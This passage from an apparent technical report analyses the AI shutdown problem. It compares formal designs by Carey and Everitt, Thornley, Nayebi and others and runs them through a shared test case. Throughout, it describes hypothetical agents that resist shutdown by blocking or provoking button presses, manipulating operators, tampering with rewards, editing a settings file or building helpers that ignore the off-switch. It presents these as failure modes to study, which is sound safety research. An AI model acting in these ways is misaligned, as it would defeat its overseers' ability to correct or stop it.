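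The match with the ban on manipulation is looser. The agent can't use threats, lies or silence to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but it can manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The human is better off on balance, so a vigilant human doesn't have to ask for shutdown. The agent may even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

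The definition also permits an agent to provoke its own shutdown, which the third of the five 2015 requirements forbids. A chatbot that frightened every user into switching it off could be obedient and cautious, and its users would count as vigilant. Thorstad also drops that requirement and asks only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Vigilance is stricter in one way, since an agent could meet Thorstad's condition without mentioning a danger that only it has noticed, leaving the human too poorly informed to be vigilant.

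The 2015 definition partly concerns intentions, since it says that the agent must not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt's version concerns behaviour and its results, which makes it easier to test from outside. Whether an agent meets their definition also depends on the particular human it interacts with, so a chatbot that is shutdown instructable with an attentive adult may not be with a child.

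### Shutting down without being told

Shutdown instructability requires somebody to supervise the agent all the time. Carey and Everitt define an alternative, shutdown alignment, for agents that have to judge for themselves. An agent is shutdown aligned if it certainly shuts down whenever

E[U | *i*] < E[U | *i*, do(S = 0)].

Alignment uses the same test as vigilance, but the agent has to act on it whether or not the human asks. In effect, an aligned agent never leaves the human in a situation where they could expect to do better if it shut down. Combined with caution, alignment guarantees that the human's expected utility is at least 0.

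Manipulate-and-invert is shutdown aligned, because the chatbot knows that it has reversed each user's request and can therefore work out what they want and act on it. But it isn't obedient, because if somebody set the request to "shut down" by hand, it would keep running. Its users are still technically vigilant under the definition, because when a user who dislikes the chatbot asks it to continue, it stops anyway, so a shutdown would make no difference.

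Every shutdown-instructable agent is also shutdown aligned. Carey and Everitt prove that an aligned agent is at least weakly shutdown instructable under four conditions:

- it doesn't shut down every time regardless of circumstances;
- its second decision settles whether it shuts down;
- it is cautious;
- it is uncertain about the human's values, so that if the human might ask for shutdown, or might fail to ask when they should, it is possible that shutdown really is better.

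The idea is that an agent that can't work out by itself what people want has to let them tell it, and then listen. The theorem doesn't apply to manipulate-and-invert because the chatbot isn't uncertain about what people want.

The formal condition about uncertainty seems stronger than it needs to be to capture this idea. It requires that shutdown sometimes be better for the human than what the agent is going to do, but an aligned agent, by definition, never lets that happen. If both expectations are calculated under the agent's actual policy, as they are in the definition of alignment, an aligned agent can meet the condition only if nobody ever asks it to shut down. The theorem therefore supports the intuition less firmly than it first appears to.

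### When the human changes their mind

An agent that guesses well can serve people without being under their control. To capture the difference, Carey and Everitt formalise an idea from Alexander Turner, a researcher who had suggested that people want corrigible agents because such agents don't get in the way if people's goals change. An agent is non-obstructive if, after any of a given set of changes to the human's values and behaviour, the human still does at least as well as under a shutdown:

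E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)].

The agent's policy stays the same, so this tests how the agent would treat a different person. Any agent that sometimes keeps running would fail for some changes, because the changed person might need a shutdown but not pay enough attention to ask for one. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were before.

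With that restriction, they prove that an agent is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. One half of the proof reuses the earlier argument. Changing what the human values doesn't affect how the agent responds to a request set by hand, so the agent remains obedient, and the restriction keeps the human vigilant.

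In the other half, Carey and Everitt construct a person whom the agent would fail. If the agent would ignore a shutdown request in some situation, this person makes that request and suffers a large loss when it is ignored. If people sometimes fail to ask for a shutdown they need, this person suffers a large loss from not asking. Suppose an agent normally provides 1 unit of utility but ignores a shutdown request once in 10,000 interactions. Someone who loses 10,000 units each time that happens would be slightly better off without the agent.

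This is why the definition requires certainty. The standard is worst-case because the theorem allows losses of any size. An agent that rarely fails could still be worth having for a person whose possible losses are limited.

Manipulate-and-invert fails this test. Suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, which is worth 1 to them, while being ignored is worth −1. They make the same requests as before. The chatbot always does the opposite of what they ask, so they get −1. If it had been off, half of them would have got what they asked for, for an average of 0. Respect-and-obey gives them 1. The two policies served the original users equally well, and the chatbot's behaviour under each has not changed.

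Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The agent that ran the power grid badly would satisfy it, since losing 5 units is better than losing 10. An agent can therefore leave people free to change their minds even if it has already removed their good options.

### An audit of earlier designs

Carey and Everitt used these definitions to compare the earlier designs of utility indifference, causal indifference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the last of these, the agent tries to maximise the human's utility but has to learn what the human values.

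*What Carey and Everitt prove about three designs*

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Whatever first action it chooses, the human is vigilant and the agent can still obey; both requests are always possible; every policy is cautious |
| Causal indifference | Full shutdown instructability | Its best policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant; at least one obedient policy exists |
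| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Shutdown alignment | The agent learns the human's values and knows what they observe; its decision settles whether it shuts down; the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown |

The guarantees for both indifference methods also require a large enough penalty for failing to shut down after a request. Causal indifference discourages the agent from building unstoppable helpers, so its guarantee requires only that some obedient policy exists. Utility indifference doesn't discourage this, so its guarantee requires that shutdown remain possible whatever the agent does first.

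Neither method explains how the human becomes vigilant. Both guarantees depend on what Carey and Everitt call a bridging assumption, that an agent with no interest in influencing the request will leave the human able to make the right one. This assumption may be false, as in their example where both kinds of agent manipulate the operator to do better on the task.

In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) provide terms for this failure. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when it influences something as a means to more utility. It has an impact incentive when its best policy affects something, even as a side effect. The indifference methods remove the incentive to control the request, but the agent can still change the request as a side effect. Vigilance also rules out harmful side effects of this kind.

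### An agent that learns what people want

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning seems to avoid the problem. An agent that wants what the human wants, and knows it is still unsure what that is, should treat a shutdown request as evidence of what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in the off-switch game, in which a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

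In a made-up example, the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for someone who knows which case it is, the person allows only the good action, so waiting is worth 6 on average. So the robot has a reason to leave the off-switch alone even without a reward for doing so.

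The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain or the person becomes less reliable. If the robot is sure that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still more than acting immediately. At 40%, waiting and acting immediately are worth the same, and beyond that the robot does better to act without asking.

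*The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on how much autonomy to give an AI agent, describes Garber and colleagues' later version of the game, in which the robot and the person each have private information and even a robot with the right goals may resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) points out a more surprising result from the same work, that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

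Carey and Everitt show that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leads to shutdown alignment if the agent learns the human's values. That guarantee is hard to combine with the theorem connecting alignment to instructability, because the theorem requires the agent to be uncertain about those values. Carey and Everitt also use two cases in an appendix to show that mistaken beliefs cause further problems.

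A person has preference 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the agent can take the action with the matching number, where 0 means shutting down. Suppose the right action is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and shutdown 0, which reproduces the paper's totals. If the agent doesn't manipulate the person, they report their preference accurately. Manipulating them first brings a small gain, and the agent believes it will increase the reported number by one, with 2 becoming 0.

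If that is true, the agent can manipulate the person, subtract one from the report, and always take the matching action. This policy averages 2/3 plus the small gain, so it is the agent's best. But suppose the agent is wrong, and manipulation has no effect on what the person says.

*The agent corrects for a distortion that isn't there*

| Preference | Report | Agent's action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
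| 0 (shut down) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (shuts down) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The average is now about −2/3, worse than the 0 the person would get from a shutdown. The person who wants a shutdown asks for it clearly and doesn't get it. The opposite mistake, trusting a report that manipulation has distorted, is about as bad. An agent that doesn't manipulate anyone and follows the report gets 2/3 in both cases, whatever it believes about manipulation.

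This is a strong argument for instructability over alignment. The learning agent has exactly the same goals as the person and does harm only because it is wrong about how people respond to manipulation. Shutdown is supposed to protect against such errors, but here the same error leads the agent to ignore the shutdown request. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* had already shown that mistaken starting beliefs could have this effect.

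### Writing the conditions into the agent

Since none of the three designs was shutdown instructable without strong assumptions, Carey and Everitt propose another. The agent maximises the expected task utility,

E[T],

but it may consider only policies that satisfy all three conditions:

- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1;
- the human is vigilant with probability 1;
- E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

If at least one policy satisfies them, the agent chooses a shutdown-instructable one. The proof is immediate, because the conditions are the definition.

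Without constraints, a chatbot that maximises conversation time never stops. Obedience forces it to stop when asked, so it can get conversation time only through respect-and-obey or manipulate-and-obey, each of which keeps half the users talking. Vigilance excludes manipulate-and-obey because the users that policy keeps are those who want to leave. The chatbot therefore chooses respect-and-obey, as intended. Unlike the indifference methods, this method needs neither a compensating reward nor a penalty of the right size.

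However, vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility. To check whether a user should have asked for shutdown, the agent has to know how good the conversation is for that user. If designers could write down U, they could build an agent that maximises it, and people would have little need to give it instructions. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves, and add that corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's utility function, so a method that needs the correct utility function as an input is unsatisfactory. An agent that knew U could still benefit from being instructable, since people might change their minds, but this benefit is smaller than the one the designers wanted.

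The chatbot example shows what happens if U is wrong. Suppose the designers believe that everyone enjoys talking to the chatbot. No user needs a shutdown under their version of U, so the vigilance condition is always satisfied. Manipulate-and-obey then passes the test and provides as much conversation as respect-and-obey, so the chatbot has no reason to prefer not manipulating its users.

### Approximating vigilance and caution

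Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the conditions without knowing U. To keep people vigilant, designers could have one AI debate the merits of a plan with another, or train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans in detail. Indifference methods might remove the agent's incentive to lie, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings might detect lies. Designers could encourage caution by penalising large or irreversible effects. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, and designers can use it without knowing which of those goals people have.

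Each of these makes it more likely that the human has the information they need, but none ensures it with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases. They don't say how close an approximation has to be. The definition does give researchers a clear target. For example, a researcher testing a debate method can ask how often people fail to request a shutdown they would have wanted, which is more useful than asking whether they found the debate informative.

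The definition of obedience doesn't refer to U, but designers must still define shutdown, which is hard for an agent that runs an electricity network or has passed its work on to others. Carey and Everitt say that ideally the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. That describes what people want but doesn't specify how to express it as a variable that takes the value 0 or 1.

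Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), reprints the paper but doesn't solve the problem of vigilance. He writes that researchers still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular how to give an AI system an incentive to provide its overseer with all the information they need. He also explains why few people had used these ideas in experiments. Most leading AI systems don't work with explicit causal models, and if a model is implicit in a system's learned parameters, researchers may not be able to extract it. A diagram can also show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and obedience, vigilance and caution depend on exactly how one variable responds to another.

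Nayebi, an outside critic, also raises the circularity objection, arguing that the framework assumes access to an explicit account of human utility. He argues that this limits its practical use and leaves open how to specify a good reward. He also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can meet the 2015 requirements that apply to a single agent and still have negative expected utility for the human, or it can violate them and still benefit the human, much as manipulate-and-invert does.

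Nayebi's own design, which ranks several separate objectives, makes the agent defer to people without requiring knowledge of U. But his proof that the design benefits the human uses Carey and Everitt's theorem, and his version of vigilance also compares the human's expected utility with and without a shutdown. He assumes that the overseer is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure this. His agent must tell the truth, which should help, but it could still omit a fact that would have led someone to shut it down.

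## Two later rivals: incomplete preferences and strictly ranked objectives

The compensating terms, penalties and vetoes in the earlier designs all belong to agents that maximise utility functions. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, asked how much of the shutdown problem would remain for other kinds of agent. In his basic model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change the chance of a press but not what happens after it. He proves three theorems, which in plain words come to this:

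- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of those preferences.
- A patient agent will accept losses now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will accept.

Proving that an agent that prefers a press will cause one requires assumptions, even though the step sounds obvious. For example, the agent's preference between two options must not change when a third becomes available, and the agent must predict its own later choices. The result about patience is awkward for designers because long projects need patient agents.

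Thornley wants designers to use the theorems to search for solutions. An agent that can be trusted to leave its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so designers can ask whether an agent could violate each condition and still be useful. Thornley chose to drop completeness.

### The knife edge

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference in this sense ends when either option improves even slightly. Someone choosing between two envelopes, each holding three dollar bills, doesn't mind which one they get, but if one envelope gains an extra dollar, they prefer that one.

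Thornley illustrates this with an agent that makes money. To be useful, it must prefer a long run that earns $2 to one that earns $1, and so on up to $4. In a short run, somebody presses the button early. The agent can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long runs. If that is the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to earning $1, and earning $3 or $4 to the short run. An agent that expects $3 from a long run may therefore have reason to prevent a press, and one that expects $1 may have reason to cause one.

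A small error upsets the exact balance. Utility indifference maintains that balance by recalculating the compensating reward for each action. Thornley instead looks for an agent that needs no balancing.

### Preferences within each length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the time before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

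Suppose a short run earns $2. A POST agent chooses at random between this run and a long run that earns $1, and also between this run and a long run that earns $3. Yet it always chooses $3 over $1 when both runs are long. A single utility function can't represent this pattern, because the short run would need the same score as two long runs whose scores differ. People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be torn after one salary rises by a dollar. A large enough raise would probably lead that person to prefer one career, but no improvement to either run leads a POST agent to prefer a long run over a short one, or the reverse.

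POST barely restricts which runs of a given length the agent prefers, so Thornley argues that it would keep even an agent that cares only about paperclips from resisting shutdown. He also thinks POST would be easier to train into an agent than full agreement with human wishes, because it is simpler. His training method, which he and colleagues have tried on simple agents, lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length.

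### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between a certain short run and a certain long one, so a disposition to choose at random between them would not lead it to resist shutdown half the time. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, since an agent that ruled one out completely could never revise that belief. All its options are therefore gambles over the same set of lengths, and POST lets it have preferences between those gambles.

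The next condition is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, a spinning wheel picks the flavour of a customer's free ice cream. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. This condition makes a POST agent neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths. More exactly, if one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses the first.

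*Thornley's example of an agent that values only paperclips*

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it comes late | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting gives it an expected 1.8 paperclips rather than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. It gets one fewer paperclip in both cases if it resists, so it allows shutdown.

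The argument requires that resisting shutdown make the agent worse at pursuing its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always will, since time and energy used to resist can't also go into making paperclips. One exception is accidental resistance, as when the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. To deal with such cases, he proposes having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

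Another exception arises when the agent learns from its own survival. An agent that resists and finds itself still running may conclude that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips from a late shutdown. Resisting is then better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, so neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply works only if resistance that takes little effort also has little effect. An agent with access to its own servers might resist effectively by changing one line in a settings file.

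### Useful, but reckless

Neutrality alone doesn't make the agent invest. Suppose it can earn $1 immediately and nothing later, or nothing immediately and $3 later. The immediate dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and the investment is better if it comes late. Thornley adds further conditions, from which he derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

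E[T | early shutdown, *a*] + E[T | late shutdown, *a*],

with one term for each possible length. The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others through training. The agent then acts as if each length had a fixed probability that it couldn't change, although its actual beliefs can be accurate.

He compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money but might also be reckless. In one of his examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early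 or late.

Thornley accepts this as a drawback but thinks it is limited, because people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value stolen money less. That is convincing for a theft of $2, but being able to stop the agent afterwards helps much less when a reckless act has irreversible results.

A neutral agent can still protect itself from accidents. In another example, a rubbish-collecting robot waits for traffic to clear because being hit by a car would stop it from working. This doesn't count as caring about when it is shut down, because Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. But if people cut the power without sending the signal, that also counts as an accident, and the agent has reason to prevent it. The agent's training must therefore treat every backup method of turning it off as shutdown.

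### Conditioning on the length

Neutrality+ has the same form as the rule in Arbital's asteroid example, which gives fixed weights to the two button states. Neutrality+ uses ordinary conditional expectations, with no intervention, so the agent can still manage the news.

Thornley describes a case in which an agent will have earned $2 by the end of its second step. Half the time its prospects are good and it could earn another $3 in the third step, but people will probably shut it down early, before that step. The rest of the time its prospects are poor, and it keeps running but earns nothing more. If the agent does nothing, only a sixth of its late shutdowns happen when prospects are good, and it earns $2.50 on average when shut down late. If it instead builds a robot in advance that resists shutdown whenever prospects are good, that share rises to four-ninths and the average to $3.33. Early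 shutdown is worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if doing so is free.

Thornley gives several reasons not to worry much. The agent has to commit itself before it knows its prospects, because after that, neutrality stops it from giving anything up to resist. The commitment also costs something, and a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building in this case. The agent would look for the cheapest method, which people would probably notice easily.

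The deterrent depends on the stakes, though. With equal weights, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, but up to about $417,000 if the possible $3 were $3 million.

### Exploitation, helpers and repairs

Agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent with less than it could have kept. Suppose an agent expects a long run that earns $3. Because it has no preference between long and short runs, it might swap this for a short run that earns $2, then swap that for a long run that earns $1. Critics worry that an agent would foresee such losses and prevent them by making its preferences complete, which would bring back the knife edge.

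Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and keep to it. After giving up the $3 run, it refuses any later swap for a worse run of the same length. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect present choices. He replies that designers only need to know whether an agent can do this, and that it clearly can. He acknowledges in a footnote that neutral agents also violate a standard axiom called independence, which exposes them to other money pumps. An agent that changed its preferences to avoid these could start resisting shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult, costly and easy to notice.

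Another objection is that the agent might build helper agents that ignore the button. He replies that the agent's easiest way to build a helper is to copy itself, and a copy would also be neutral. The agent would probably have to train a capable helper that was not neutral, and would then face the same problems as a human designer, as Goldstein and Robinson also argue. People could also watch for that kind of training more easily than for every form of resistance.

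This may be true of today's methods, but it depends on how hard it is to build other kinds of helper. Neutrality applies to the timing of the agent's own shutdown. If a helper that ignored the button made more paperclips for every possible length of the agent's run, a neutral agent would build it.

Thornley writes that Armstrong's and Holtman's agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, and he claims this gives his design an advantage. He overlooks Holtman's penalty for losing the means of shutdown. His own agent also has a similar weakness. Repairing a rusty shutdown button takes resources and changes only the chance of an early shutdown, so a neutral agent won't do it.

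### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi, a computer scientist, keeps complete preferences but tries to prevent the agent from trading safety for success at its task. He begins with a result about the limits of a single reward. It concerns an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a reward and can take two special actions. One shuts the agent down, after which its reward is zero forever. The other tampers with the reward, permanently replacing it with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. The reward function also wrongly scores some catastrophic states as positive.

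If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, the tampered reward is 3, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, then tampering earns a total of 30 and honest work at most 10, so the agent tampers. It also refuses to shut down whenever it expects more than zero reward from continuing, and Nayebi constructs an environment in which it passes through a catastrophe to collect a prize. He concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind.

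His alternative has five separate terms. The one-round version adapts the off-switch game so that an assistant that acts without waiting for approval also disables the switch.

*Illustration: Nayebi's five terms, with made-up weights*

| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 60 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works | 40 |
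| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 30 |
| Caution | Minus the average change in its ability to pursue a range of other goals | 25 |
| Task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum. With these weights, waiting scores at least 60 − 30 − 25 − 10 = −5, even if the assistant lies, is as incautious as possible and fails at its task. Acting without approval scores at most −60 + 30 + 10 = −20, even if everything else goes perfectly. The assistant therefore always waits. This proof depends on the limit on the task score. If a task could be worth 30, acting could score up to 0, and waiting would no longer be guaranteed to score higher.

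Here the weight on deference only has to be large enough, whereas utility indifference needs a compensating reward that is exactly right. A large weight also gives the assistant no incentive to cause its own shutdown, because it gets the same deference score whatever the person decides.

The weighted sum is still a single number, so Nayebi's argument about tampering would apply to his own design if the assistant could replace the sum with a constant more than twice as large as any value it could otherwise reach. The theorems about the design rule this out by assuming that its rewards stay as written.

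### What the ranking guarantees

In the one-round game, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has the least possible impact on other goals. It maximises the task score within those limits. Part of the result comes from the rules of the game, under which waiting never damages the switch, so the proof of switch access needs no condition on the weight on switch access. The proof about caution needs the penalty for a breach to have a minimum size, and the made-up weights assume that any breach carries a penalty of a full unit. If the smallest penalty were 0.01, the weight on caution would have to exceed 2,000, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

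In the last step of the proof, the assistant chooses whichever truthful, low-impact message leads to the best expected task score, so it also has a reason to be selective about which truths it tells.

Nayebi extends the theorem to designs with errors in the learned reward and in planning. For the made-up weights, the chance of a violation is at most

(planning error + 4 × reward error) / 3.

A planning error of 0.1 and a reward error of 0.05 would give a limit of 10%. The reward error is the largest over all possible histories, on a scale where total scores reach 100. A small average error isn't enough, because an agent that searches for high scores may find the rare histories where the reward error is largest.

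His multi-round theorem needs even stronger assumptions. The safety margin in each round has to outweigh everything the agent could gain later. Larger weights can achieve this only if the agent values each round less than a third as much as the one before, so a reward three rounds away counts for less than 4% of an immediate one. For more patient agents, he suggests limiting the rewards. But limiting the total reward in every round also limits the present safety margin, so it is unclear how this would help. Thornley's third theorem describes a similar conflict between patience and safety.

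If the reward and planning are exact, the chance of a violation over many rounds is zero. Otherwise, the upper bound on that chance grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 0.3 times as much as the one before, the bound includes a factor of 1 for a single round and about 73,000 for ten. Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits no violations, his bound shows only that the probability of almost complete loss over ten rounds is at most about 95%.

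The multi-round guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the expected task utility in every safe round to be at least the maximum possible for one round. This can hold only if every safe round reaches that maximum, in which case the formula allows no error.

The design also requires approval for every action, while a POST agent can act without asking. Seeking approval may be reasonable for an assistant that makes a few important decisions, but it would slow down an agent that takes thousands of small steps an hour.

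Helper agents satisfy the fourth requirement by definition, because Nayebi stipulates that every helper inherits the five terms. He recognises that somebody could overwrite those terms. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the requirements, because such a procedure could also determine whether any computer program eventually stops, which is impossible. He argues that people can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps by running it repeatedly. But under the test in his proof, an agent counts as safe if the estimated chance of a violation is below a quarter, so an agent that violates the requirements in one run out of ten could pass.

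## The same test case run through each design

The test case from the start of this report gives an agent four possible first moves. If it simply works, it earns 10, or 0 if somebody presses the shutdown button. It can also block the button, which lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, or provoke a press, which raises the chance to 0.9. Either move reduces its earnings by 1. The fourth move is to create a helper agent that ignores the button, which earns 11 whether or not the button is pressed. A plain maximiser and an agent with utility indifference both choose the helper, while a causally indifferent agent chooses plain work if its penalty is above 1.

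The same choice can be used to test the designs that have a shutdown utility S, if S is 0 after a clean halt and −10 when anything is still running after a button press. Some of the other designs need extra assumptions, and several results depend on those assumptions.

### Holtman's layer and the committee

Without its penalty for losing the means of shutdown, Holtman's layer scores the four moves at 10, 9, 9 and 11, because the compensating reward restores the 10 points that the helper loses on S. The agent therefore builds the helper. With the penalty, the agent does plain work instead, provided the threshold is above −10, the value of a halt with the helper still running, and no higher than 0, the value of a clean halt. The threshold of 5 that Holtman used for his car factory would fail here. No move reaches it, so the agent would incur the penalty whatever it did and would still build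 the helper. The dispute over Holtman's helpers has no single answer in this case, because the result depends on a threshold that designers must choose in advance.

In the committee, the task subagent scores plain work at 10, each of the two manipulations at 9, and the helper at 11. The shutdown subagent scores the helper at −10 and the other three moves at 0. If the default is to do nothing, both subagents score it at 0. The shutdown subagent vetoes the helper because it scores below the default, and the task subagent prefers plain work to the two manipulations.

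The shutdown subagent gains nothing from plain work either. The argument for the committee assumes that neither subagent gets its best outcome by default, but here doing nothing guarantees a clean halt, which is the best outcome S allows. The agent therefore works only if the shutdown subagent consents despite being indifferent. If work carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a machine running, the work would score −0.01 on S and the subagent would veto it. If the work included safer brakes worth 2, the subagent would consent, but it would still veto work that included both the brakes and the helper, which scores −8.

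### Agents that want to be shut down

The agent that Goldstein and Robinson propose chooses whichever action gives it the highest chance of ending up off. On the payoffs above, that chance is 0.5 for plain work, 0.1 for blocking, 0.9 for provoking and 0.5 for building the helper, so the agent provokes a press.

Their design also includes a promise to shut the agent down once it has done its work. Suppose the agent expects people to keep this promise with probability *q*. Plain work then ends in shutdown with probability 0.5 + 0.5*q*, which is higher than the 0.9 from provoking people if *q* is above 0.8. But this assumes that people don't shut down an agent that tried to provoke them and failed. In the test case, such an agent still does its work, for a task score of 9. If the promise covers that agent too, provoking ends in shutdown with probability 0.9 + 0.1*q*, which is better than plain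 work for every *q* below 1. To make plain work the best choice, people have to withhold shutdown from agents that misbehave, and the agents have to expect this.

Under this goal, the agent has no preference between plain work and building the helper, since both lead to its own shutdown with the same probability. If the helper made the work more likely to get finished, the agent would prefer to build it. Conitzer raises the more direct concern that an agent might release other powerful AI systems before it shuts down, to make sure its shutdown succeeds. An agent that counted the helper as part of itself would avoid building it, because part of the agent would then never stop.

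The agent's choice changes again under Conitzer's stricter wording, which requires the agent to press the button itself. If it sees no way to reach its button, it follows its secondary goal and builds the helper as a plain maximiser would. If it still hopes to reach the button, it has reason to stop its owners from shutting it down first.

### Obedience and vigilance

The payoffs describe only the task, but Carey and Everitt's conditions also depend on what the human wants. Suppose running the agent is worth 1 to its operator in half of all cases and −1 in the rest, and shutdown is worth 0. Suppose also that an operator left alone presses the button exactly when running is worth −1.

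The constrained agent maximises its actual expected task score, which is 5 for plain work, 8 for blocking, 0 for provoking and 11 for building the helper. It is not allowed to build the helper, because in this model shutting down the agent means shutting down its helpers too, and this one would keep running after a shutdown request. The constraint would rule out the helper even if it scored 11 million, so designers don't need to find the right penalty.

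Each way of blocking shutdown fails a different condition. If the agent cuts the cable, a request no longer leads to shutdown, so the agent isn't obedient. If it talks operators out of pressing the button, four in five of those who need a shutdown don't ask for one, so they aren't vigilant, provided they have enough information to know they need it. Provoking operators into pressing the button meets all three conditions, since a vigilant human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, but it scores 0 on the task, so the agent does the plain work instead.

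Suppose that operators press the button half the time but need a shutdown only a tenth of the time. An agent that talks them out of exactly the unnecessary presses meets every condition and scores 8, so it does this instead of plain work. This could be a useful service or manipulation, depending on how the agent persuades them. The conditions allow both, although the 2015 requirements say the agent should have no incentive to prevent any press.

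### Comparing runs of equal length

A POST agent that satisfies neutrality compares the moves separately for early and late shutdown. Blocking and provoking each earn 1 less than plain work in both cases, so the agent rejects them. Building the helper earns 11 in both cases, while plain work earns 0 under early shutdown and 10 under late shutdown, so neutrality requires the agent to build the helper.

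This result depends on whether the agent cares about what the helper makes after the agent's shutdown. Thornley writes each run as a list of what the agent gets at each step, and the list ends at shutdown, so later output may not count. The helper's score for early shutdown is then only what it has added or subtracted by that point. If it has lowered the score by less than 1, the agent still builds it under Neutrality+ with equal weights. If it has lowered the score by more than 1, the agent does plain work. Redefining length as the time until every helper has also stopped leads to the same sum. That change removes the benefit of a helper that keeps running after the button is pressed, but the agent can still prefer to build the helper for what it adds before then.

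Thornley's main reply is that the easiest helper to build is a copy of the agent, which would be neutral too. If output after shutdown counts, a copy in the test case scores 11 + 0 = 11, because it earns 11 when nobody presses the button and halts with the agent when somebody does. A helper retrained to ignore the button scores 2 × (11 − *c*), where *c* is the amount by which retraining reduces its earnings in each case. The agent prefers the copy, as the reply requires, only if *c* is more than 5.5, half of what the helper would otherwise earn.

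### Ranked objectives

Nayebi's assistant waits for approval before it acts. The made-up weights of 60, 40, 30, 25 and 1 still satisfy his conditions if a task can be worth as much as 11. If the assistant made four in five button presses fail, it would lose 0.8 × 40 = 32 points on switch access and gain 3 on the task, so it leaves the button alone.

The switch term should work that way, but Nayebi's formula can't detect a broken switch. It counts the switch as working if a person's "off" reply leads to a shutdown state, and it defines shutdown states to include every state that such a reply leads to. The switch therefore always counts as working, and the term is always zero. Designers would need to define shutdown separately. Otherwise, protection against blocking comes from the caution term and from the person who has to approve the move, who would presumably refuse if they understood it.

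The assistant gains nothing by provoking someone to press the shutdown button. It loses points if it switches itself off, lies to alarm people or does damage, and even an honest, harmless provocation lowers its task score.

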